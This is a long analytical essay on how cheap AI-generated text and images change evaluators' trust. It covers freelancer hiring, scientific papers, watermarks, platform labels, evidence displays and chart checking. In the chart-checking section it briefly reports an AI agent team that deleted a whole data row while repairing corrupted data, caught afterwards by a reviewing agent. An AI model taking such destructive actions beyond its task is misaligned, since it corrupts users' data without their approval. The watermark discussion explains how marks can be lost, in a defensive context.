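None of these experiments shows that more people now believe false things. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that generative AI would not have much effect on false beliefs, because demand, not supply, limits misinformation. False stories were already cheap to make and easy to find, yet the average internet user saw very few of them, and producing more would not give people more time to read them. Most of the audience was a small group of very active people who distrusted institutions or were strongly partisan.

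They also doubted that better-looking fakes would matter much. Photoshop had been available for decades, but forgers often didn't use it, perhaps because a slick picture can seem less authentic. Journalists could use the new tools too. Because reliable news is much more common than misinformation, they estimated that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance.

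Later events mostly support them on public misinformation. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) conclude that traditional influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered more than AI in the 2024 elections. The fake satellite image of the American radar also fits their account, since it spread widely despite its maker's mistakes.

However, the elections were an early test, since GPT-Image-2 did not come out until April 2026. Simon and colleagues also drew mainly on evidence from wealthy democracies, and acknowledged that the effects could be larger elsewhere. Quality does seem to matter once someone sees a fake, since realistic images in the experiment made people more likely to believe false headlines.

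The argument is much weaker for receipts, bank statements and photographs of damaged goods. A newspaper reader can ignore a fake story, but a claims clerk has to look at every receipt. The audience's demand for fakes is irrelevant here because the sender is the one who wants the fake. These cases limit Simon and colleagues' conclusion but don't contradict it, since they mention scams as a separate problem that deserves attention.

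Better image models deceive people more often where fakes are more common. Suppose, using invented figures, that they raise the share of fakes people believe from 20% to 30%. Someone who reads 10,000 news items, 10 of them fake, will believe one extra fake. A company that receives 10,000 receipts, 500 of them fake, will pay out on 50 extra fakes.

Better fakes can also do harm by making people distrust genuine material. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false but too sceptical of true news. This is evidence against the idea that the public is gullible, but similar scepticism could hurt people with real complaints. Tan and colleagues mention reports of customers who allegedly used AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds. The platforms said they couldn't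 tell whether the pictures were altered, so they risked either refunding a false claim or rejecting a genuine one.

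## Job applications and scientific papers after good prose became cheap

Employers and journal editors, like the claims clerk, have to deal with whatever people send them. Both fields also have years of applications and papers from before ChatGPT, so researchers can measure how useful good writing was to evaluators before and after its release.

When a cue such as good prose becomes easy to produce, evaluators should keep trusting it only if it is still more common in good work than in bad. If it is equally common in both, they should ignore it, and if it is more common in bad work, they should count it against the author.

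Suppose half the applicants for a job are strong, but the weak ones rely on AI more, so 90% of them send a letter tailored to the job, compared with 60% of the strong ones. A tailored letter then lowers the chance that its sender is strong from 50% to 40%. These numbers are invented, and real employers can't see what share of each group sends tailored letters, so they may react too little or too much to receiving one.

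### What a tailored application was worth

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 small coding jobs advertised on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. The jobs drew 2.7 million applications, each made up of a price, called a bid, and a short written proposal.

Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade about 1.6 million of the proposals from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five were about tailoring to the job, including whether the freelancer had read its details and understood its goal. The other four were relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The tailoring criteria counted double, but added nothing to the total if the proposal was almost identical to another by the same freelancer. The total ran from 0 to 18.

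Click records also showed how long each freelancer took to apply after opening the advertisement. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half. Freelancers who took longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A tailored proposal was therefore evidence that a freelancer had put a little effort into that particular application and was more likely to do good work.

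The researchers estimated the value of a better proposal by how much a freelancer would have to lower their bid to get the same increase in their chance of being hired. The "after" column covers jobs posted from late March 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score (0–18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
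| Change in the chance of a five-star finish per extra point, among those hired | +1.7 percentage points | about 0 |

Employers had cut the value they put on a good proposal by 42%, but by then it no longer predicted good work at all, which suggests they were still giving it too much credit. However, the comparison of finished jobs covers only people who were hired, and employers may have had other good reasons to hire someone with a weak proposal.

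Employers placed little value on surface polish even before ChatGPT. Galdin and Silbert found no detectable willingness to pay in that period for the four general criteria, which included clear English and a professional tone. Employers were paying for signs that the freelancer had read the advertisement.

In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave paying members a button that wrote proposals for them. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, which few people had reached unaided. Among these proposals, those that took longer to send scored slightly lower, so a high score no longer indicated effort.

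The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, which could have changed how employers chose. But employers began giving proposals less weight soon after ChatGPT's release, and even less after the site added its own tool. This timing suggests that AI writing was the main cause.

### Who gets hired, according to a simulation

The records don't show a freelancer's ability, so Galdin and Silbert estimated it with a model. They assumed that able people find it easier to write a good proposal, and used bids and writing times from before ChatGPT to work out each applicant's ability and the lowest price they would accept. Then they removed the proposals from the model, leaving employers to choose by price, reputation, country and time of application.

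In this simulated market, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tended to have somewhat higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage once price mattered more. Those who were both very able and expensive had the largest drop, 24%. Average pay fell by 5%, but employers came out about even because they paid less for weaker work.

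Nobody has observed these changes in hiring. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, cite the 19% as if it were a measured effect of AI use, but it describes a market in which proposals carry no information and employers look for no other evidence. Real employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024. The 19% is better read as an estimate of how much proposals used to help able people than as a count of jobs those people have lost.

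### How employers adjusted

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what employers on the same site did when the writing tool appeared. They used 5.8 million applications for programming and marketing jobs from January to September 2023, and measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the advertisement.

After the launch, the link between tailoring and a callback (a private chat with the employer) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and a job offer disappeared. Employers could not see who had used the tool, yet the callback link fell by 70% for letters written with it and by 36% for the rest. Employers may have recognised some of the AI letters. The fall for the other letters suggests that they had begun to discount good letters in general, though some of those applicants could have been using ChatGPT.

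Employers who had recently hired someone on the site adjusted more than those who hadn't (51% against 29%). Laboratory experiments on fluency suggest that employers would adjust much more slowly than they did, since few of them had hired often enough to learn from their mistakes. They had probably heard about ChatGPT or noticed that they were suddenly receiving dozens of well-tailored letters.

Employers relied less on the letters and more on reputation. The link between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, how many freelancers completed or how much employers paid. That is some evidence against a large loss of quality, but it covers only the first five months and can't show whether the work went to different people.

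Editing the AI-written letters may still have helped. Freelancers sent more than three-quarters of them within a minute of generating them. When the same person spent about three minutes longer than usual on a letter, the chance of an offer was higher by roughly two-thirds of the average rate. But people may spend longer on applications for jobs that suit them, so the editing itself may not explain the difference.

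### Complex writing in scientific papers

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To infer AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and recorded how its wording differed from the originals. They classed a later abstract as AI-assisted if its wording was similar enough to the rewrites, and counted its author as an AI user from then on.

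In all three archives in the study, AI users went on to post more papers than similar authors who had no such abstract: 36% more on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increase was 43–89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24–46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names and workplaces are a rough guide to first language, but the difference is what one would expect if AI saves the most time for people writing in a second language.

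Kusumegi and colleagues then checked whether the complexity of a paper's abstract, based on the length of its sentences and words, was related to publication in a journal or conference. Complex prose is harder to read, but it was valuable as a cue because writing it well took skill. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

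The researchers conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak science. That is hard to establish with their measure of quality, because a weak paper would count as good if its prose fooled the reviewers. The reversal shows that reviewers tended to reject these papers. They may have recognized poor research despite the prose, or they may have disliked prose that sounded like ChatGPT and marked down sound research too. Publication is also slow, and a preprint posted in spring 2024 had only weeks to appear in a journal before the study ended. The ICLR scores avoid this delay but still come from people who had read the prose.

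The detection method almost certainly misses authors who edit AI text heavily, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. Lightly edited papers are therefore overrepresented among those it flags, so the reversal may apply more to careless use of AI than to AI help in general.

False alarms could also exaggerate the rise in output. Suppose the method wrongly flags 10% of human-written abstracts. An author who never used AI would have a 10% chance of a false flag in a half-year with one paper, but a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) in one with five. The author's supposed start of AI use would therefore tend to fall in a busy period. The researchers found a rise with several methods and thresholds, so false alarms are unlikely to explain all of it, but they don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase.

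The data also end before most of the growth in AI writing. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham found that almost no economics papers from 2022 had a passage that a detector classed as AI-written. The share has since risen to about a quarter of NBER working papers and nearly half of economics papers on arXiv, and the rise sped up in 2025.

### Whether readers can tell, and whether they mind

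*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) tested how experts respond to the prose itself. The researchers took 150 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT and had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, write a new abstract for each paper and edit the original. Sixty-nine readers who knew the field rated the abstracts and chose their favourite of the three versions.

About half the readers had to guess how each abstract had been written. They were right 35 times out of 98, or 36%, when random guessing would give 33%. One reader attributed an AI abstract to "a well educated researcher". These readers suspected some AI involvement in 18 of the 32 human abstracts but in only 13 of the 33 that AI had written from scratch. With so few abstracts, that difference could be chance, but it is no evidence that their suspicions helped.

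Readers who didn't know how each version of an abstract had been written had no clear favourite. Of those who knew, 55% chose the AI-edited version. This doesn't look like blind trust in polish, because the editing gave no detectable advantage until readers knew about it. A stronger model might have produced more appealing prose, and people outside machine learning may be less accepting of AI help.

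Readers rated abstracts higher when they believed a person had written them. They may have marked down abstracts they thought were AI-generated, or they may have assumed that good abstracts were written by people. Either way, an author's reputation could suffer from a guess that is hardly better than chance.

### When good prose counts against the author

Employers of freelancers moved most of the way from trusting tailored letters to ignoring them, and some scientific reviewers have gone further. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran an AI detector on about 970 papers submitted to its track for position papers, which argue for a view. It decided to reject 178 of them without review for breaking its rules on AI use, and said it might do the same to another 123 unless their authors provided evidence of substantial human engagement. In its June newsletter, NeurIPS (2026)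 said one reason for the policy was the extra checking that AI-written papers require of reviewers.

The organisers were enforcing a rule rather than expressing a dislike of a style, but the detector's verdict is based on style. Nearly a third of the submissions were therefore flagged because of how they read, even though the arguments in them could have been good and the authors' own.

The organisers say they checked for significant numbers of false alarms. Even a low rate can be unfair if one group is wrongly flagged more often than another. Zhang and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which detectors often mistook the more predictable wording of non-native speakers for AI. Suppose 700 of the papers were entirely human-written, half of them by native speakers, and the detector flagged 1% of the native speakers' papers and 5% of the others. It would wrongly flag about 21 papers, 17 or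 18 of them by non-native speakers.

Human readers make the same mistake. One reader in Akpinar and colleagues' study assumed that a human-written abstract came from "a non-English speaker", then decided that its structure might point to AI. Someone writing in a second language can therefore arouse suspicion whether or not they use AI to fix their English. That help is very useful to them, though. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 21 million abstracts and found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024, most of all among authors working outside English-speaking settings. The researchers think AI is helping these authors meet journals' language requirements.

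### What evaluators use instead

A track record is the easiest replacement for good prose as a sign of quality. It is harder to fake than a letter, but capable newcomers don't have one. On Freelancer.com, people who had never been hired sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards. A careful proposal had been one of their few ways to stand out, and employers began to give it less weight just as more newcomers were applying. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that scientific editors will similarly rely on an author's university or fame. That would undo some of what second-language writers have gained.

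Employers can also ask for evidence that AI can't easily supply. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models a market in which applicants can send a written application and do a supervised work trial. AI saves weak applicants more effort than strong ones, so a slightly better application no longer proves ability. Strong applicants have to send a far better one or do a longer trial. In some versions of the model, employers still identify every strong applicant and the AI company makes a profit, but total welfare is lower than without AI because the extra effort and money spent proving ability outweigh the work AI saves.

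Trials take a lot of employers' time too. Spending ten minutes assessing a short task from each of 63 applicants would take an employer more than ten hours, for a job that pays about $108. A sensible employer would test only a few people, probably chosen by reputation.

Another option is to let an AI system do the first reading. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* reports that at AAAI-26, an AI conference, authors and committee members rated AI reviews above human ones at finding technical errors. An AI reviewer that checks the argument could make prose quality matter less.

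But AI screening can still reward well-written applications. Pagan and colleagues had eleven language models write cover letters for 500 pairings of a real CV with a real job, and nine of the models score them. The scorers broadly agreed on which models wrote the best letters, and rewarded features such as readability and closeness to the advertisement. When they also saw the CV, the most favoured writing model gained only 0.12 points on a ten-point scale. Even so, when strong candidates used one model and weaker candidates another, the worst combination moved about two of 25 strong candidates behind weaker ones. Letters from the two small models that run free on a laptop scored lowest, so an applicant who can't afford a subscription may lose out to a less suitable one who can.

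## Labels, watermarks and automatic checks in place of appearance

Companies, lawmakers and researchers have proposed replacements for appearance as a sign of reliability, including labels, hidden marks and automatic checkers. Different tools check whether an AI system made an item, where the item came from, or whether evidence supports its claims, and only the last of these bears directly on whether the claims are true.

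How much an item's origin matters depends on what the item is supposed to be. If an image model made a supposed photograph of a bomb crater, the picture is not evidence of a bombing. Learning that an AI system made a bar chart is much less informative, because a chart is not a recording and its numbers may still be right.

### How watermarks and signed records work

A watermark is a hidden pattern that software can find. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), a matching detector can recover Google's version even after someone has cropped, compressed or screenshotted the file. The detector checks for this pattern, whereas the people and models that tried to spot forged receipts judged whether a picture looked real.

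A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. According to OpenAI's help page on provenance signals, its textGrain system prepares several adjusted sets of the language model's probabilities before each token. The sets favour different tokens but average out to the original probabilities. A secret key selects one set, and the model picks the next token at random using those probabilities.

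Suppose a model is equally likely to write "big" or "large". A watermarking system can use a secret key to give one of the words an 80% chance each time, favouring each equally often so that both still appear equally often over many sentences. A detector with the key can work out which word the system favoured each time. In 100 such choices, watermarked text will contain the favoured word about 80 times and ordinary text about 50 times. Ten choices are much weaker evidence, since ordinary text has about a 5% chance of matching the key eight or more times.

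The method also works less well when there are few possible wordings, as in the answer to a maths problem. In OpenAI's tests, with the false positive rate set at 1%, the detector caught 69.0% of watermarked texts in Spanish but only 42.2% in Romanian. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark in the languages where detection was weaker. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text in the EU, but it gives the detector only to approved research institutions and similar bodies, so an ordinary reader can't use it to check an email.

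Under an open standard called Content Credentials, software attaches a note to a file saying which tool created or processed the file and when. It also adds a cryptographic signature, a code calculated from the file and the note with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has changed the file or the note. Camera makers and news organisations use the standard, so a signed note can also be evidence that a photograph is genuine.

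Uploading, resizing or converting a file can remove these records, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). A screenshot copies the picture but not the attached record. It often preserves a watermark, which is part of the picture, though heavy cropping or compression can destroy that too. OpenAI therefore adds both a record and a watermark to its images.

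Anyone can now check for these watermarks with Google's detector, which opened to the public on 7 October 2026 and reads marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, writes that finding one "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. OpenAI says more cautiously that a mark shows that one of its tools probably processed the file, but not how much the tool changed it. For example, a photograph of a real receipt could carry a watermark because a customer asked ChatGPT to brighten it.

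A negative result means even less. Rijo points out in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026) that a clean scan can't prove a person made a file. The mark may have been damaged, or the forger may have used a tool that doesn't add one.

The watermark in the State Department's map of Africa let Reuters link the image to OpenAI's tools, but only after people at the conference had seen the errors and shared them. The watermark could not show whether the map placed Nigeria correctly, because a correct map from the same tools could have carried the same mark. Scanning the slide for a watermark beforehand would probably not have helped, since the person who made the map presumably already knew they had used AI.

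### What platforms do with the marks

Most people will never run a detector, so they depend on social media companies to read a file's provenance signals and display a label. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested this by uploading content with standard provenance signals from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of it. They also commonly stripped the signals after upload, so anyone who downloads the file has less to check.

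The researchers also collected 10,722 public posts and had experts examine 500 of them. They looked for deepfakes, which EU law defines as generated or manipulated content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Only 33% of the deepfakes they found on sensitive subjects had a label from the platform. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks in its output, with four extra months for systems already on the market. People who publish deepfakes must disclose them, but the law exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, which could cover a large share of social media users.

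With coverage this low, a missing label is weak evidence that a post is genuine. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are deepfakes, and platforms label 33 of the deepfakes and none of the genuine posts. Then 67 of the 967 unlabelled posts are deepfakes, or about 7%, compared with 10% of all posts.

### How an AI label changes belief

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 Americans and Britons. In the first, people saw 16 news headlines and rated either their accuracy or their own willingness to share them. Half the headlines were true, and half were written by ChatGPT rather than by people. Participants who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human versions of the same stories.

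Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. Labelling false headlines as false lowered their ratings by 9.33 points. The AI label had only a small effect on each headline, and it didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones because it reduced belief in both.

The second experiment showed that people overestimate AI's role when they see an unexplained label. The label made them more sceptical when the researchers gave no explanation, or when they said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. It did not when they explained that AI had only improved the wording or written a first draft. A newspaper that uses AI to tidy its prose and adds the label without explanation would thus lose some trust, because readers would assume AI had done more.

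According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), people find unlabelled items more credible when others carry a warning, even after researchers have explained the labelling policy. If platforms miss two-thirds of deepfakes on sensitive subjects, labelling the rest could make the missed ones more believable.

A study described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) found that AI labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with generated images, as intended. But the labels also made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated with generated images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. People seem to have treated an image's origin as a guide to whether the claim was true.

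Labels that warn of potential harm do more than plain AI labels to discourage people from sharing misinformation, according to the same review. But somebody still has to check the content before adding these warnings. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with labelled content, so creators, like curl's bug reporters, have a reason not to disclose AI use.

### A display of evidence

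Zhang and colleagues proposed showing readers how much evidence supports a text instead of who wrote it. Their display, Provenance Density, appears beside the text and shows how many claims were verified, such as "5/5", and lists the sources.

To test it, they prepared one true and one fabricated summary on each of three topics: silk, matcha and quantum computing. The fabricated summaries matched the true ones in length and scholarly tone but included inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" and a molecule called "Theanine-B". Each of the 81 participants rated three summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One was plain text, one had a "Made with AI" banner and one had the evidence display.

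| | Fabricated summaries | True summaries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Ideal evidence display | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

The researchers set the display's values by hand, giving full marks to true summaries and none to fabrications. The experiment therefore shows that people will follow a display that is always right, and the researchers call the result an upper bound. They did not test fabrications with high scores, which they name as a key next step.

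The topics were also unevenly spread. All the true summaries without a signal were about quantum computing, while the fabrications without one were about silk or matcha. If people find quantum computing hard to believe, that could have hidden some ability to spot the fabrications. It might also explain why true summaries scored higher with the AI banner than without it, the opposite of the penalty Zhang and colleagues associate with such labels. A gap of 4.15 points is too large for the topics alone to explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

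### Why the real score barely worked

A working display needs software that can tell which claims have support. Zhang and colleagues' system splits a text into separate claims, searches the web for each one and looks at the top three results. It gives each result a reputation of 1 for sites such as government pages and Wikipedia, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for most others. It multiplies that by the cube of the share of the claim's keywords that appear in the result. Adding up these values gives the claim's support, s, and the score for the whole text is

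D = (1 − P) × tanh( (1/5) × Σ s^1.2 ).

The sum runs over all the claims, and tanh rises from 0 and levels off near 1. P is a penalty for inconsistency. The system has the language model answer the same question five times, and P is the share of pairs of answers that contradict each other. If four answers agree and the fifth contradicts them all, four of the ten pairs are contradictory, so P is 0.4 and the score falls by 40%.

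Five claims with one perfectly matching, reputable source each would score tanh(1), or 0.76, if there were no inconsistency. If each source contained only half the keywords, the score would be about 0.08. Adding five invented claims with no support to the first set would leave its score at 0.76, because the formula adds up support without dividing by the number of claims. The system also matches words rather than meaning, so a Wikipedia page debunking the story that Einstein failed maths could count as support for the story because it contains "Einstein".

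The researchers tested the system on 200 answers from a small language model. Another model judged 41 of them to be wrong. The researchers measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation of right from wrong answers would give 1.

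The full score had an AUC of 0.535 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.64), so it may have been no better than chance. Web evidence alone scored 0.470, and the consistency check alone scored highest, at 0.601. The consistency check reached 0.918 on questions about recent events, but that figure is based on only three wrong answers. The check misses errors that the model repeats every time. It also needs the original question, which a reader who finds the text online may not have.

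Such a display could itself mislead readers. On the 150 questions about established knowledge, 38 answers were wrong, yet the average score was 0.79, above the 0.7 that the researchers treated as high trust. The score separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, so many of the 38 probably scored above 0.7 too. A reader who would have doubted the prose might believe it because of the panel next to it. A forger can also fake the panel without the software, by having an image model draw one that reads "5/5 claims verified".

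### How well models check charts

Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, found that three recent language models with image input outperformed people on a chart-reading test of 53 questions about values, trends and comparisons. They then asked the models to list anything misleading in 2,855 faulty charts and 285 corrected ones. The table shows how many of the reported faults did not match the researchers' answers.

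| Wrongly reported faults per chart | Faulty charts | Corrected charts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.53 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.82 | 2.19 |

The models raised about as many false complaints about corrected charts as about faulty ones. Some were matters of taste, including the most common one, that part of a chart was too small. But someone who discarded every chart that drew a complaint would lose many good ones.

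Blasilli and Angelini (2026), in *True (VIS) Lies*, used real charts from 2,336 COVID-19 posts, half of them misleading. They asked 16 models to interpret each chart and decide whether it was misleading. The best model, GPT-5.4, had a correlation of 0.231 with the correct answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If it missed misleading charts as often as it wrongly flagged sound ones, it was right about 62% of the time. The models also gave much the same explanations for misleading charts as for sound ones.

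The Visualization Design Lab found that most misleading COVID-19 charts broke no common design rule, which partly explains why automatic checks have difficulty catching them. To detect a conveniently chosen date, for example, a model needs information about what happened before it.

Giving models a list of faults to look for seems to help them find problems in charts. Das and Mueller (2025), in *MisVisFix*, report that their tool, using older models, correctly identified 96% of chart problems. The tool gave the models a catalogue of 74 known faults and led them through the chart step by step. The tests are too different to compare directly. Ordinary users are also unlikely to write such instructions.

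Giving a model the data doesn't guarantee a good check either. In *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization*, Kashireddy, Fariha and Jasim (2026) planted five errors in a table of 100 emergency calls and gave it to four models along with a chart. Every model noticed a missing value. Without hints, only GPT-5 noticed that two columns gave different times for the same call, or that the same coordinates belonged to different places.

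Attempts to fix the data could make it worse. When the researchers split the work among several AI agents, a team using Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted a whole row because its postcode was corrupted, though the team's reviewing agent caught the deletion. A chart made from the remaining rows would look normal. The researchers planted only one example of each error, so the study gives no reliable error rates, and newer models may do better.

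### Checking an infographic by hand

People can check charts too, but examining the picture more closely is often the wrong first step. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *AI Detection Reporting Guide* describes a fact-checker who declared an AI image authentic because a hand had five fingers instead of six, but image models could by then draw hands correctly. Some of the guide's quick checks could also go out of date, such as asking whether a person looks too polished for the scene. Its advice to verify an urgent audio request by calling an official number should stay useful for longer, because it doesn't depend on how the audio sounds.

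Suppose an infographic shows lead in a town's drinking water tripling last year, from 4 to 12 micrograms per litre. It has a bar for each year, 15 smaller bars for the town's districts and a source line naming the water authority's annual report. The times below are rough estimates for someone who is used to reading charts but isn't a water specialist.

| Check | Time |
|---|---|
| Search for other reports of the rise | 3 minutes |
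| Find the two town-wide readings in the authority's report | 5 minutes |
| Compare the bars with their numbers and find out what each reading measures | 6 minutes |
| Ask for the data and any code, then redraw the chart | 20 minutes, plus perhaps days of waiting |

Fact-checkers call the search *lateral reading*, because they leave the item and check other sources before studying it. If lead had tripled, the authority or a local newspaper would probably have reported it. Finding no such report is a good reason not to share the infographic yet, though it doesn't prove the claim false. The reader should search for the authority's website rather than follow a link or web address in the picture, which could be as false as the chart.

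The authority's report may give a different figure, which would settle the matter. If it confirms both numbers, the reader still needs to know whether they measure the same thing. Perhaps the 4 was an average for the whole town and the 12 was the highest reading from a single tap. Both numbers would then be genuine and the bars the right height, but they wouldn't support the claim that lead had tripled.

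It makes sense to check the details that the headline depends on. If one of the 15 district figures is wrong, checking three at random has only a 20% chance of finding it, and the error might not matter anyway. There are only two town-wide readings, and they matter more. Comparing the bars with the numbers takes less than a minute, but a match shows only that the chart is internally consistent.

The data are worth requesting if the claim is important and the published report leaves doubts. The individual readings would show whether the authority tested the same taps in both years, and the code that made the chart would show whether the chart left out any rows. A refusal leaves the claim without support that anyone else can examine, though it doesn't prove the infographic wrong.

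All four checks would take 34 minutes of work, but most false infographics shouldn't need them all. Suppose the search exposes half, the authority's report another 30%, and the comparison of readings another 10%. The last 10% need the data. The average time to reject a false one is then

3 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 8.7 minutes.

At that rate, a reader could reject the 76 polished but unreliable items from the earlier example in about 11 hours, instead of 25 hours at 20 minutes each. Publishers could save readers more time by linking each infographic to the exact table on the authority's website. Attaching a copy of the table would help less, because a forger can invent a table as easily as a chart.
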